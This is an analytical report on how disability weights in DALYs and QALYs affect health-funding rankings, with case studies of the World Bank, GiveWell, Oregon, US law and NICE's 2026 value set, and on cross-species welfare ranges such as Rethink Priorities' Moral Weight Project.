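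### Where weights matter little and where they decide the ranking

The effect of the weights on a burden estimate depends first on how much of the burden comes from deaths. WHO's revised figures for 2004, in millions, show how much this varies. The last column gives the increase in the total if every weight doubled, ignoring the adjustment for people with several conditions.

| Cause | YLL | YLD | DALYs | Increase if weights doubled |
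|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower respiratory infections | 184 | 2 | 186 | 1% |
| Cancers | 200 | 4 | 203 | 2% |
| Cardiovascular diseases | 341 | 19 | 360 | 5% |
| Chronic respiratory diseases | 84 | 45 | 129 | 35% |
| Mental and neurological conditions | 36 | 209 | 245 | 85% |
| Musculoskeletal diseases | 4 | 91 | 95 | 96% |
| Vision and hearing disorders | 0 | 48 | 48 | 100% |

Doubling every disability weight would barely change the totals for pneumonia and cancer, but it would raise the total for mental and neurological conditions from 245 million to 454 million DALYs, above that for cardiovascular disease.

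A programme's estimated benefit can be sensitive to the weights even if the total burden of the disease it targets is not. Preventing strokes saves many lives, so the weights affect the result only slightly. Rehabilitation after a stroke may save none, so its whole measured benefit depends on the weights for the long-term consequences of stroke, which range from 0.021 to 0.567 in the GBD 2010. A funder should therefore check how much of a programme's averted DALYs come from preventing death and how much from reducing disability, rather than how deadly the disease is.

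Weights cancel out when two programmes prevent the same health state. If cataract surgery and trachoma treatment both prevent blindness, the one that prevents more years of it per dollar is the better buy at any weight above zero. The weight also cancels out of the percentage change in a condition's burden over time. If the weight for blindness is half what it should be, the estimated burden of blindness is too low by half in both 2010 and 2023, but the percentage change between those years is unaffected.

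The weights for common, mild conditions look precise because their absolute errors are tiny, but their relative errors are large. The interval for mild anaemia runs from 0.002 to 0.011, so the upper end is more than five times the lower, compared with about two times for blindness and 1.6 times for acute schizophrenia. If 100 million people have a mild condition with the same interval as mild anaemia, their burden could be anywhere from 200,000 to 1.1 million DALYs a year. Wording and anchoring add to the uncertainty, and most rival methods have disagreed most about mild conditions.

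Duration multiplies any error in a weight. A weight that is 0.05 too low understates the burden of a week-long illness by about 0.001 DALYs per person, and that of a condition lasting 60 years from birth by 3 DALYs. Infertility, deafness from childhood and intellectual disability last for many years, and their weights are among those that differ most between weight sets.

Treatments that ease a condition without curing it can be the most sensitive to uncertain weights, because their benefit is the difference between two weights. Mathers and Stevens assumed that a hearing aid improves hearing by one level of severity. If it moves somebody from severe to moderate hearing loss, the gain is 0.032 − 0.023 = 0.009 DALYs a year with the GBD 2010 weights, but 0.167 − 0.050 = 0.117 with WHO's. The benefit differs thirteenfold between the two sets, although the weight for severe hearing loss differs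 only fivefold. At an invented cost of $50 a year per user, averting one DALY costs about $5,600 with the GBD 2010 weights and $430 with WHO's. With the GBD 2013 weights, which followed the revision of the description, it costs $380.

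## What funders and governments did with disputed weights

To show that a disputed weight changed a decision, an analyst would have to repeat the calculation with the rival weight, find that the ranking changed, and show that officials had followed the original ranking. Hardly any case records include all three steps. Costs, drug prices, politics and the quality of the medical evidence also affect spending, and they often change at the same time as the weights. The records contain more information about how institutions handled the disputes.

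### The World Bank's essential packages

The World Bank's 1993 *World Development Report* was the first large-scale use of disability weights. It combined estimates of each disease's burden with the cost of treating it, and urged governments to pay for a minimum package of services that averted many DALYs for little money. The package included childhood vaccines, tuberculosis treatment, and care for pregnant women and sick children. Fox-Rushby found that by 2002 planners had used similar analyses to design minimum packages in more than 20 low- and middle-income countries, and that the World Bank had often based loans on the results. She thought that poor countries whose loans depended on DALYs were unlikely to develop their own measures.

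The disability weights probably had little influence on the core of the package, since most of these services mainly prevent deaths. The package also included school deworming, which is an exception because its measured benefit depends on how bad a mild chronic infection is judged to be.

Some of the early criticism had nothing to do with the weights. In *The Rise, Critique and Persistence of the DALY in Global Health*, Parks describes two such objections from economists. Michael Reich complained that the 1993 report didn't tell governments what to do when cost-effectiveness and equity conflict. Jeffrey Hammer argued that a ministry should count only the health gains people would not have had without its services, since private clinics might have provided the same ones. Acting on either objection could change a package of health services more than revising a weight would.

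The clearest record of budgets following DALYs comes from Tanzania. Before a study of health spending there, each programme's share of the money was above or below its share of the burden of disease. Afterwards the two matched almost perfectly, and the budgets for immunisation and for supervised tuberculosis treatment fell significantly. Parks blames the cuts on the DALY's 3% discount rate, which reduces the value of protecting people in the future. (She writes that at this rate future lives lose all their value after 23.4 years, but they lose only half of it.)

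Discounting may have contributed, but matching budgets to burdens seems a bigger problem. When a vaccination programme works, few cases remain, so the disease accounts for little of the current burden, however many deaths the programme prevents. The disability weights can't have mattered much, because most of the burden of measles and tuberculosis comes from deaths.

### Disease Control Priorities and WHO-CHOICE

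Two other projects made cost per DALY averted a common way to compare health programmes. Disease Control Priorities grew out of a World Bank review that also informed the 1993 report. Its first edition came out in 1993, its second in 2006 and its third, in nine volumes, between 2015 and 2018. Its editors draw largely on existing studies. WHO started the other project, WHO-CHOICE, in 1998, and instead calculates the costs and effects of programmes itself, region by region, using a common method.

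A collection of existing studies can mix different sets of disability weights. If one team gave blindness a weight of 0.60 and a later team gave it 0.195, a cataract programme would look about three times as cost-effective in the first team's study as an identical programme would in the second's. WHO-CHOICE avoids this problem within any one round of its estimates.

For years, WHO-CHOICE called a programme "very cost-effective" if averting a DALY cost less than a country's annual income per head, and "cost-effective" if it cost up to three times as much. Where income per head is $400, the programme in the earlier example, which prevents a year of blindness for $100, is very cost-effective under the pre-2010 weight or WHO's later one. Under the GBD 2010 weight, it costs $513 per DALY averted and is only cost-effective. Where income per head is $2,000, it is very cost-effective under all three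 weights. Because the bands are so wide, the choice of weight often doesn't change a programme's rating, but many programmes also fall in the same band, and the ratings give a ministry no way to choose between them.

WHO staff warned in 2016 against using these bands as a decision rule. The third edition of Disease Control Priorities also considered whether a service protects families from ruinous medical bills and whether it helps the worst off. Neither project sets a budget. A ministry may fund a recommended service for several reasons, so its choice alone doesn't show how much the weights influenced it.

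### The eye-care campaign

After GBD 2010 cut the weight for blindness to 0.195, two Australian eye specialists, Hugh Taylor and Konrad Pesudovs, led an international campaign to have it reassessed and took their case to *The Lancet*. Flinders University reported that the new weight put blindness below neck pain (0.221) and getting drunk once a month (0.259). Taylor said it "didn't pass the common sense test". He praised the researchers' work in general but asked for experiments on how much the answers depended on the wording of the questions.

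The request was reasonable, and later experiments on hearing loss showed how much wording can matter. The campaign's other evidence was weaker. In surveys, people name blindness and cancer as the two things they fear most, but people who imagine a disability tend to overlook how much of their life would stay the same.

The GBD researchers kept their description of blindness, and the weight stayed low. WHO raised its own weight, but as part of a correction that covered many conditions, so it isn't clear that the campaign caused the increase. Flinders University reported no effect on funding for eye care. There may not have been one, since charities that treat only eye disease don't need the weight to choose between their programmes.

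### GiveWell's own values

GiveWell, an American organisation that recommends charities and directs donations to them, starts from GBD weights for illness but sets its own values for trading illness against death and income. On GiveWell's scale (2025), doubling one person's consumption for a year is worth 1 unit and averting one YLD is worth 2.3. Averting a death is worth 84 units for a newborn, 134 for a child aged five to nine and 86 for a 40-year-old.

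GiveWell's example for illness is clubfoot, a deformity present from birth that causes pain and makes walking difficult. GiveWell uses a weight of 0.237, taken from a condition it considers comparable. Correcting 100 cases for 50 years is worth 100 × 50 × 0.237 × 2.3, or about 2,725 units. Choosing a comparable condition requires judgement, and GiveWell says it checks whether the published weights look sensible before using them.

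GiveWell got the figure of 2.3 by dividing the value of averting a death at each age by the years of life remaining, then averaging the results for ages 10 and over. For older children and adults, a year lost to illness therefore counts about as much as a year lost to death, as in the DALY. Deaths in infancy count for much less than in the DALY. A newborn's death is equivalent to about 37 YLD (84/2.3), whereas the GBD counts it as more than 80 lost years. GiveWell kept the GBD's scale for illness but more than doubled the value of treating illness relative to saving newborns.

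A small change in a disability weight can change how a funder's options rank. GiveWell's *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes* estimates very roughly that $10,000 could double the consumption of 15 very poor people for a year, correct clubfoot for eight children, or prevent two children from dying of malaria. GiveWell values a lifetime free of clubfoot at 30 units and the death of a child aged one to four at 127, so the three options come to 15, 240 and 254 units. Raising the clubfoot weight from 0.237 to just over 0.25 would reverse the order of the last two. That change is small compared with the GBD intervals for weights of roughly this size, which typically extend about a third in either direction. The number of deaths prevented is also rounded, so a ranking this close is unreliable.

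#### How GiveWell's values changed

In 2008 GiveWell preferred not to adopt any single measure and left the hardest judgements to donors. By 2017 it relied mainly on values chosen by its staff. In early 2019 these values were 48 units for a child's death and 85 for an adult's. Some values changed from year to year as staff joined and left, and staff knew little about the lives of the people they were trying to help.

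GiveWell paid the research organisation IDinsight to survey about 2,000 people living in poverty in Ghana and Kenya. Respondents valued saving lives more highly relative to income than GiveWell's staff did, and valued young children's lives much more highly than adults'. GiveWell combined these answers with its earlier work and set the value of preventing a death at 100 for both young children and adults. After surveying about 70 of its largest donors in 2020, it adjusted the values by age.

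IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports that many people surveyed in Ghana and Kenya resisted putting a price on life. A substantial share chose to save one more life no matter how many others would have received cash instead. Their answers show that they put lives first but don't provide an exchange rate between lives and cash.

GiveWell says it has given more to health than to raising incomes partly because of these values. It expects that if it doubled the value it places on consumption, it would fund more programmes that raise incomes and fewer that save lives. This is unusually direct evidence that weights affect spending, but it concerns the trade-off between preventing deaths and raising incomes. GiveWell's account doesn't describe a grant decision that a different disability weight would have reversed.

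Fistula surgery repairs an injury, often from childbirth, that leaves a woman leaking urine or faeces. GiveWell points out that the operation may also reduce stigma and improve mental health, benefits that its current values for illness, death and income might miss. If GiveWell added a separate value for stigma, it would have to check that the GBD weight didn't already include some of it.

In 2023 GiveWell also used a different measure, effects on life satisfaction, to compare the psychotherapy charity StrongMinds with one of GiveWell's top life-saving charities. It still found StrongMinds less cost-effective.

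GiveWell calls its approach unsatisfactory and says it lacks a clear rationale. It publishes a tool that lets donors enter their own values and see how its top charities compare. In 2025 it commissioned new studies from IDinsight on how people in low-income countries trade off health, income and wellbeing.

### Oregon and American limits on QALYs

Disputes over QALYs, whose weights run from 0 for death to 1 for full health, have affected government policy more than disputes over DALYs have. In 1989 Oregon decided to extend Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, to more residents by covering fewer services. A state commission surveyed about 1,000 residents by telephone to value different states of health, and in 1990 it ranked some 1,600 pairs of conditions and treatments by cost per QALY.

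The first ranking put dental caps above surgery for ectopic pregnancy, a condition that can kill. Costs contributed to this at least as much as the weights did, because a cap is so cheap that even a small benefit looks like good value. The commissioners abandoned the ranking. For their next list, they sorted treatments into broad categories, such as those that prevent death, and moved many items by hand.

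Oregon needed federal approval, and in August 1992 the health secretary, Louis Sullivan, refused it. He objected that the plan in substantial part valued disabled people's lives less than other people's, which would violate the Americans with Disabilities Act. The state then removed the survey's quality-of-life values from the ranking and relied more on whether a treatment prevented death. The federal government approved a revised plan in 1993, and it took effect in 1994.

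The refusal clearly changed the method, but its effect on patients is harder to establish because cost per QALY had stopped determining the order before Sullivan saw the plan. A new survey would not have answered his objection, since he objected to the use of such values as well as their accuracy.

Congress has since restricted QALYs in other programmes. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, which funds comparisons of treatments, from using a cost per QALY as a threshold. It also bars the health department from using one to decide what Medicare, the federal insurance for older and disabled people, covers or pays. The ban also covers similar measures that discount the value of a life because of disability. In 2022, when Congress allowed Medicare to negotiate drug prices, it told officials not to use evidence in a way that treats extending the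 life of an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person as worth less.

In May 2024 the health department issued a rule that bars organisations it funds, including state Medicaid programmes, from denying or limiting care on the basis of a measure that discounts the value of extending life because of disability. The rule addresses one half of the disability-rights dilemma, the lower value placed on saving a disabled person, and still allows measures that count every added year equally. A future administration could withdraw it more easily than Congress could repeal a law. A bill to ban QALYs from federal health programmes altogether passed the House of Representatives in February 2024 but did not become law that session.

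Researchers can still calculate QALYs. The 2010 law mainly prevented Medicare from starting to use a fixed cost per QALY to make coverage decisions. It probably changed few decisions directly, because Medicare had never used one.

### NICE and the value set for England

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service in England on which treatments are worth their cost. It measures patients' health with the EQ-5D, a standard questionnaire on everyday functioning, pain and mood. Researchers survey the public to estimate a value set, which assigns a QALY weight to each pattern of answers. The original questionnaire has three severity levels per question, and the newer one has five.

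Researchers released a value set for the five-level EQ-5D in 2016 and published it in a peer-reviewed journal in 2018. The health department and NICE asked a separate research unit to check it. According to NICE's *Expert advice on the EQ-5D-5L valuation set for England*, the unit found serious problems with the data and the statistical model, and concluded that the set was not fit for purpose. The unit questioned whether respondents had understood the questions and whether their answers depended on the interviewer, but the set's creators disagreed with its assessment.

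NICE told drug companies not to use the new value set. They could still collect answers with the newer questionnaire, but had to convert them to the old value set, which is based on interviews from the early 1990s. In 2019 NICE commissioned reports from four outside experts and asked them not to discuss their findings with one another. It planned to let both sides check the drafts for factual errors and to publish the reports.

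The Office of Health Economics, whose team had led the rejected study, said it believed some statements in the review were incorrect. In a later commentary, it complained that NICE had never clearly specified the purpose of the check, and that academics asked to find shortcomings in a study will always find some. This criticism is partly fair. Rejecting the new set meant keeping the old one, so NICE needed to know which was better, not whether the new one had flaws. But NICE did ask the four experts whether to use the disputed set in the meantime.

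#### The 2026 replacement

A second study had an independent team checking its data and model at set stages, and its researchers published a new UK value set in 2026. Before adopting it, NICE commissioned a reanalysis of 39 past decisions, which NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) summarises:

| Type of medicine | Number of decisions | Median change in QALYs gained | Median change in cost per QALY |
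|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 17 | +13.7% | −12.0% |
| Other conditions, life-extending | 11 | +9.6% | −8.8% |
| Other conditions, not life-extending | 11 | −37.0% | +58.8% |

The last group includes medicines for migraine, psoriasis, eczema and ulcerative colitis. The split occurs for the same reason that a lower disability weight increases the measured benefit of saving lives and reduces that of cures. The new set generally gives ill health a higher value, so an added year of life counts for more and an improvement counts for less. In an invented example, a skin condition has a value of 0.6 untreated and 0.8 treated under the old set, and 0.75 and 0.87 under the new one. The benefit of treatment falls from 0.20 to 0.12 a year, while the value of an added year of life with treatment rises from 0.80 to 0.87.

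ISPOR's *How Is Health Valued in the United Kingdom?* (2026) reports that the reanalysis advised bodies such as NICE to consider these effects before adopting the set. NICE acknowledged that people with some disabling conditions, including multiple sclerosis and Duchenne muscular dystrophy, might lose out. It promised to train its committees and reminded them that they can be flexible. It also argued that the new values reflect what the public wants now, which is a good reason to update them but does little to reassure the patients affected.

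Lamb (2026), writing for the British drug industry's association in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, reports that NICE confirmed the change on 27 August 2026. The association had reanalysed 71 appraisals and warned that patients could lose access to some medicines, a conclusion in which the industry has an obvious interest. NICE expected no significant harm to access, partly because most of the medicines that fared worse add so few QALYs that a small price cut can offset the change. Outsiders can't check that argument because it relies on confidential prices.

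It will be hard to tell from NICE's future decisions who was right, because in April 2026 the government also raised the range that NICE can normally accept from £20,000–£30,000 per QALY to £25,000–£35,000. Under the median changes, a medicine that improves quality of life at £22,000 per QALY would now cost about £35,000 per QALY, the top of the new range. A cancer medicine at £39,000 would fall to about £34,000, within the range. If NICE approves the cancer medicine, both changes will have helped, and a lower price may have too.

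### Comparing the responses

These institutions responded to disputes over weights in five main ways:

| Response | Example | What applied afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the weights | GBD in 2010, NICE in 2026 | Values from a new survey |
| Keep a second set | WHO from 2013 | Two weights for the same condition |
| Let users supply values | GiveWell | GiveWell's values for its own grants, and a tool for donors who disagree |
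| Wait for a better study | NICE from 2018 to 2026 | Values from the early 1990s |
| Forbid the measure | US federal law | Often no published weight |

Replacing the weights makes most sense when the old ones come from poor or outdated data. NICE's reanalysis is the best evidence in any of these cases, because it reran real appraisals with the new value set and showed who would gain before the change took effect. It couldn't show how committees would have voted or how companies would have priced their drugs. NICE will leave existing recommendations in place unless it has another reason to review them, so it could judge two similar migraine drugs with different value sets because one company applied a year earlier.

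Waiting carried its own risks, although it looked cautious. If the 2026 values are right, NICE spent eight years overvaluing many treatments that only improve quality of life and undervaluing most cancer drugs. At the time, NICE had no reliable way to tell whether adopting the rejected set would reduce those errors or add new ones.

A second set of weights shows users that experts disagree, but it also lets them pick the figure they prefer. Similarly, users had two counts of blind people for 2010, WHO's estimate of 39 million and the GBD's of 32.4 million. In *The Global Burden of Disease (GBD) 2010 Study*, a briefing for the International Agency for the Prevention of Blindness, Kate Taylor (2012) suggested using WHO's figures for advocacy, because they were official, and the GBD's for planning services. She had a reason for each choice, but her advice meant that campaigners would quote the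 higher number.

Averaging rival weights produces a single set but can hide the disagreement. Parks describes a survey in which health professionals in Canada and Kenya valued 15 states caused by birth defects. The two groups differed sharply on two of the states. Canadians gave cleft lip and palate a weight of about 0.25, while Kenyans considered it much milder. The researchers published the average and concluded that weights did not seem to differ significantly between cultures. A Kenyan hospital that used the average would give cleft repairs a higher priority than the Kenyan professionals' weights implied.

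Letting users supply their own values works well for donors, who can spend their own money according to their own views. A public insurer can't give every taxpayer a separate budget, so it has to choose one set of values or find a rule for combining them. Even GiveWell, which offers donors the tool, needs a single set of values for the grants it makes itself.

Banning a measure can be the right response for people who think it is wrong to place less value on saving a disabled person, whatever the surveys find. But Medicare still has to decide how much to pay for drugs that relieve pain and drugs that extend life. Those prices imply some rate of exchange between the two, and officials who are barred from calculating that rate don't have to publish or defend it.

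## Studies that estimate welfare weights across species and for digital minds

GiveWell and NICE weigh benefits to some people against benefits to others. A donor choosing between helping hens and helping children also needs to know how much welfare a hen can gain or lose. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises funders, spent May 2021 to October 2022 estimating this for 11 farmed species in its Moral Weight Project. The philosopher Bob Fischer led the project and edited the resulting book, *Weighing animal welfare* (2024).

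### How the Moral Weight Project reaches a number

The project assumes hedonism, the view that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences make a life go well or badly. It also assumes unitarianism, the view that equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them. If both are right, a hen's welfare weight depends on how intense her best and worst experiences can be, relative to a human's.

Welfare ranges compare intensity at one moment, so a chicken with a third of the human welfare range is not therefore worth a third of a person, who lives much longer. In an example from Rethink Priorities, an animal with a range of 0.5 and a lifespan of 10 years has a sixteenth of the total capacity for welfare of a human who lives to 80. Lifespan matters when comparing whole lives, but not when comparing equal periods, such as a year in a cage and a year of illness.

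Nobody can measure the intensity of a hen's pain directly, so the team looked for traits that might vary with it. According to different theories, pleasure and pain mark some information as urgent, let an animal compare options as different as food and safety, or help it learn. On any of these theories, animals that represent the world in more detail, make more complex decisions or have richer emotions might feel more intensely. The team therefore reviewed research on more than 90 traits, including parental care, navigation and the ability to stop a response that no longer earns a reward.

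Duffy, in *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, sets out the calculation for each species:

1. Reviewers mark each trait "likely yes", "lean yes", "lean no", "likely no" or "unknown".
2. A computer turns each mark into a probability. "Likely yes" gives a random value between 75% and 100%, "lean no" gives one between 25% and 50%, and "unknown" gives zero.
3. The computer uses these probabilities to decide at random which traits the animal has, and adds them up. Traits that the team is confident about count five times as much as the others.
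4. It turns the sum into a score and divides that by the human score, assuming that humans have every trait.
5. It adjusts the result for the rate at which a flashing light starts to look steady to the animal, which may indicate how much the animal experiences in a second. The team gave this a 28% chance of mattering.
6. It multiplies the result by the probability that the animal is sentient, meaning that it has pleasant or unpleasant experiences at all.

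The computer does this 10,000 times for each of eight models, which convert the total into a welfare range in different ways. If an animal has 60% of the human total (an invented figure), a model that uses the total directly gives it a range of 0.6, while one that cubes the total gives it 0.22. Another divides the traits related to feeling by the cognitive ones, which can put an animal above a human. A ninth model uses only the animal's number of neurons relative to a human's. The published results give all nine models equal weight.

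The team started from probabilities of sentience that three researchers had published in 2019, based on their own judgement. That list did not include salmon, so the team started from the figure for crabs. It then adjusted each figure by comparing the species' score on indicators of sentience with the score for unconscious processes in humans. To limit the adjustment, it raised the ratio of the two scores to the power of ¼, so a ratio of 2 counts as only 1.19. Duffy calls the exponent somewhat arbitrary. The median probability was 0.97 for pigs, 0.90 for chickens and 0.33 for salmon.

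### Results and revisions

The results below are shares of the human welfare range and already include the probability of sentience. The first column of means comes from Duffy's document, whose other figures differ slightly from the published ones.

| Animal | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Mean | Mean in the 2024 book |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.005 | 0.515 | 1.031 | 0.484 | 0.44 |
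| Chickens | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 | 0.326 | 0.40 |
| Shrimp | 0 | 0.031 | 1.149 | 0.190 | 0.27 |

The low ends come from the neuron model, which makes up 11% of the mixture. Its values are far below those of the other models, so the 5th percentile falls among them. The figure of 0.005 for pigs is their neuron count relative to a human's. Without the neuron model, the low end would be about 0.2 for pigs and 0.09 for chickens, but the medians would hardly change.

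The range for shrimp runs from zero to more than the human value, so it rules out almost nothing. Duffy adds that the ranges reflect only uncertainty within the method, not doubts about the method itself.

Rethink Priorities calls the figures placeholders. If hedonism is true and the animals are sentient, it thinks there is a 65% chance that the welfare ranges of humans, pigs, chickens, carp and salmon are all within a factor of ten of one another.

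The book changed the estimates most for small animals. Its mean for shrimp is nearly nine times the earlier median but only about 40% above the earlier mean, which a few very high results had raised. The book's medians are close to its means, so the median for shrimp rose a great deal, while the mean rose much less.

*Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project* (Brobin, 2026) describes a version, apparently the book's, that uses three models instead of nine. One gives every species the same welfare range, one uses neuron counts and densities, and one adds up 48 behavioural traits. The equal-range model probably explains part of the rise for shrimp. Rethink Priorities had left it out of the earlier results because critics could accuse the organisation of rigging them in favour of animals.

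The earlier results also included a median of 0.002 for silkworms. According to *Effects on microorganisms are much larger than those on animals and plants*, Fischer now thinks the method does not apply to silkworms or equally simple organisms.

### Converting an animal's condition into DALYs

To compare an animal programme with a human one, an analyst multiplies four numbers:

DALY-equivalents = time × share of the animal's range × range relative to a human's × probability of sentience

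Suppose an animal spends one year in a condition that takes up 0.3 of its welfare range. Its range is a tenth of a human's, and it has an 80% chance of being sentient (all invented figures):

1 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.024

Sparing 42 such animals the condition for a year would count about as much as averting one DALY.

Rethink Priorities equates a DALY with one year of the difference in welfare between a neutral state and the average for a person in full health, which covers only the upper half of the human range. The animal's share must therefore also be measured against half its range, usually the half between neutral and its worst state. An analyst who measured a share of 0.3 against the whole range would have to double it to 0.6.

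In Rethink Priorities' example, hens have a tenth of the human welfare range. A caged hen is halfway between neutral and her worst possible state, and a hen in a cage-free barn is a quarter of the way there. Moving hens from cages to barns therefore averts (0.5 − 0.25) × 0.1 = 0.025 DALY-equivalents per hen per year.

This calculation treats both species' ranges as symmetrical around neutral. If a hen's worst state were nine times as bad as her best state is good, and the human range stayed symmetrical, the result would be 0.045. (Rethink Priorities gives 0.225 for a case with a hen's range of −9 to 1 and a human range of 0 to 100, but these figures imply 0.0225, so the decimal point seems to have slipped.)

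The published ranges already include the chance of sentience, so analysts who also multiply by the fourth factor count it twice. With the published median for chickens, the cage reform averts the equivalent of 0.25 × 0.332 = 0.083 DALYs per hen each year, so averting one DALY in a year takes 12 hens. It takes 2,000 hens at the 5th percentile and about five at the 95th.

The share is often little more than a judgement. Animal welfare scientists seldom score welfare on a scale with fixed end points, so analysts have few measurements that could show whether a caged hen is half or a tenth as badly off as she could be.

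### Objections to the estimates

Many people think that a good human life also contains knowledge, friendship and achievement, which a hen has little or none of. Rethink Priorities replies that pleasure and pain also matter a great deal on most other theories of welfare. It estimates that rejecting hedonism might lower its figures by about two thirds, but not by much more. That would leave a figure of about 0.11 for chickens.

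The reply succeeds against theories that treat pain as one of several important things, but not against the view that the other things make the human welfare range a hundred times larger, which would put chickens at about 0.003. The trait review provides no evidence on whether that view is right. Even at 0.003, a cheap campaign that helps millions of hens could compare well with human health programmes, so the disagreement won't always change the decision.

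Other people think human welfare counts for more because it is human. Rethink Priorities finds this view very hard to defend but accepts that anyone who holds it could reasonably discount the estimates by some factor.

#### The choice of traits

Brobin objects that the method records each trait as present or absent. Shrimp and bonobos may both count as social, although bonobos probably have far more complex social lives. He expects simpler animals would score lower if the list had 5,000 traits instead of 48, because sophisticated animals have a greater number of narrow skills. The contribution of some traits is also unclear. Anxiety might make an animal's worst moments more intense, or it might just crowd out other feelings.

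Fischer agreed with all of these limitations, but replied that correcting them would move the estimates in different directions. Allowing for degrees would lower some, while filling the gaps in research would raise those for fish and flies.

Rethink Priorities' *The Welfare Range Table* reports that many of the least-known traits are affective, meaning that they concern feelings, and these should matter most under hedonism. Uneven research may also distort the ranking of species. Bees ranked above salmon, with medians of 0.071 and 0.056. Rethink Priorities finds this implausible but kept the result because it had no non-arbitrary way to correct the scores.

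Researchers have no independent measure of welfare ranges to check the results against. *Welfare comparisons within and across species* calls this problem underdetermination, meaning that the same data support several conclusions. Suppose a pig's stress hormones double in a crate and a hen's rise by half in a cage. The pig may be suffering more, or the same amount of suffering may produce a larger hormone response in pigs, and researchers could not tell which by taking more hormone readings.

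In his reply to Brobin, Fischer calls the models toy models that nobody should trust on their own. He writes that they make sense only alongside a general argument that species probably differ little if hedonism is true, and a policy of not assuming differences that researchers can't justify. This approach is defensible when evidence is thin, but it partly assumes the similarity between humans and chickens that appears in its results. Someone who expects large differences could read the same review and keep her view.

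#### Neuron counts

The best-known rival method compares numbers of neurons. Pigs have about 0.005 times as many neurons as humans, chickens 0.002 times and shrimp 0.000001 times. With these ratios as welfare weights, about 1,600 hens, instead of 12, would have to be moved out of cages for a year to match one DALY.

Brobin, drawing on work by Adam Shriver, is also sceptical of using neuron counts to estimate welfare ranges. Many neurons may serve tasks such as arithmetic and contribute nothing to feeling. Neurons also differ in size, firing rate and number of connections, so two animals with equal counts could have very different welfare ranges.

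Some analysts raise the neuron ratio to a power instead of using it directly. Vasco Grilo, commenting on Brobin's post, found that an exponent of 0.188 reproduces the book's estimates fairly well. That exponent gives chickens a welfare range of about 0.32. But he considers exponents from 0 to 2 reasonable, so a chicken's welfare range could be anywhere from equal to a human's down to about six millionths of it.

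A donor who is unsure which method is right can't simply average the estimates, because the result depends on which species she uses as the unit. Suppose she thinks a chicken's welfare range is equally likely to be 0.37 or 0.0024 of a human's. The average is 0.19. If she instead uses the chicken as the unit, a human's range is equally likely to be 2.7 or 417 times a chicken's. The average is then about 210, which makes a chicken's range about 0.005 of a human's. The first result is almost 40 times the second.

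Philosophers call this the two envelopes problem. The project calculates its means with the human range as the unit, which favours animals. Its medians avoid the problem because the middle value stays the same whichever species is the unit.

### Measures that borrow the DALY's form

Veterinary researchers have adapted the DALY for animals, mostly to compare diseases within one species. In *Welfare-Adjusted Life Years (WALY)*, Teng, Devleesschauwer and colleagues (2018) added years lived with impaired welfare to years lost to early death for ten dog diseases. They asked 61 veterinarians which of two described dogs had better welfare, and anchored the answers with rating and time trade-off questions about five conditions. With the time trade-off anchor, losing a limb had a weight of 0.117 and respiratory distress had a weight of 0.857.

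A weight of 1 on this scale means the worst welfare imaginable, and the veterinarians' answers put death at about 0.56. Counting a lost year as 1, as the DALY does, therefore treats losing a year as being as bad as spending it in the worst state imaginable. Teng and colleagues calculated the totals both ways, and the choice changes how diseases rank. Dilated cardiomyopathy, a heart disease that shortens dogs' lives by years, ranks as worse than a disorder of the neck vertebrae if a lost year counts as 1 (7.40 against 6.49), but as slightly less bad if it counts as 0.56 (4.27 against 4.61).

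Both ends of the scale refer to a dog's own welfare, so the weights contain no comparison with other species. Adding the total for dogs to one from the same survey for carp would treat the worst year for a carp as equal to the worst year for a dog. Teng and colleagues suggest comparing species by the proportion of a life affected. Three weeks of misery for a chicken killed at six weeks would then count as much as six years of misery for a dog that lives to twelve.

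Another measure, animal life years suffered, leaves out early death. *Framework for integrating animal welfare into life cycle sustainability assessment* defines it as:

number of animals × ((life duration − slaughter duration) × (1 − life quality) + slaughter duration)

The formula ignores lost years because death may be a relief for an animal whose life is full of suffering. As a result, a farm with poor conditions can lower its total per animal by slaughtering earlier. The formula has no term for species, so a year at a quality of 0.6 adds 0.4 whether the animal is a shrimp or a pig.

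A few measures include such a term. *A framework for quantifying the multisectoral burden of animal disease* describes one that adjusts for a species' degree of self-awareness and another that adjusts for the value people place on it. Neither adjustment is a welfare range. An animal could feel intense pain without recognising itself in a mirror, and people's affection for dogs is not evidence of how much pigs feel. Researchers have not yet used these measures much.

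Suffering-adjusted days, developed by the charity incubator Ambitious Impact, are closer to the Moral Weight Project's approach. They count time in pain, weighted by intensity, and adjust for the animal's welfare range and its chance of being sentient. Uncertainty about welfare ranges therefore makes these estimates uncertain too.

#### Putting a price on animals

*zDALY* (Torgerson, Rüegg and colleagues, 2017) measures the burden of diseases that pass between animals and people. It counts harm to animals as the money farmers lose, divided by national income per head, and adds this to the human DALYs. The death of a $500 cow adds 0.5 in a country where average income is $1,000 a year, while the death of a $1,000 cow adds only 0.025 where average income is $40,000.

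Livestock can account for most of the total. Brucellosis, a bacterial infection that makes cattle and sheep miscarry, caused about 1,075 DALYs among people in Kyrgyzstan and the equivalent of 10,085 among animals. But the measure gives a cow's own welfare a weight of zero, so a painful disease that doesn't affect milk, fertility or price adds nothing to the total. *Assessment of the burden of rabies in one health approach control program* has since applied the measure to rabies in an Indonesian district, where it kills both people and dogs.

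*Provision of a method for the economic valuation of animal welfare benefits* (2025) presents a way to put a monetary value on animal welfare in British policy appraisal. An expert panel scores a policy's effect on welfare on a scale from 0 to 100, and a survey finds what consumers would pay to raise the score of each of six types of farm animal. The panel's score concerns how the animal fares, but the weights between species come from what consumers would pay. If consumers care little about a species, it gets a low weight even if its animals suffer greatly.

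### How funders use cross-species weights

Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, recommended two grants totalling $315,500 to Rethink Priorities in March 2021 for research on moral weight and on which beings matter morally. According to the grant text reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Rethink Priorities — Moral Patienthood and Moral Weight Research*, Open Philanthropy hoped to use the research to compare opportunities within farm animal welfare, set priorities across causes and update the assumptions behind its "worldview diversification", which means dividing a budget between different moral outlooks. A funder that divides its budget this way depends less on any one weight than one that ranks everything by cost per DALY-equivalent. The grant text doesn't show whether a budget later changed.

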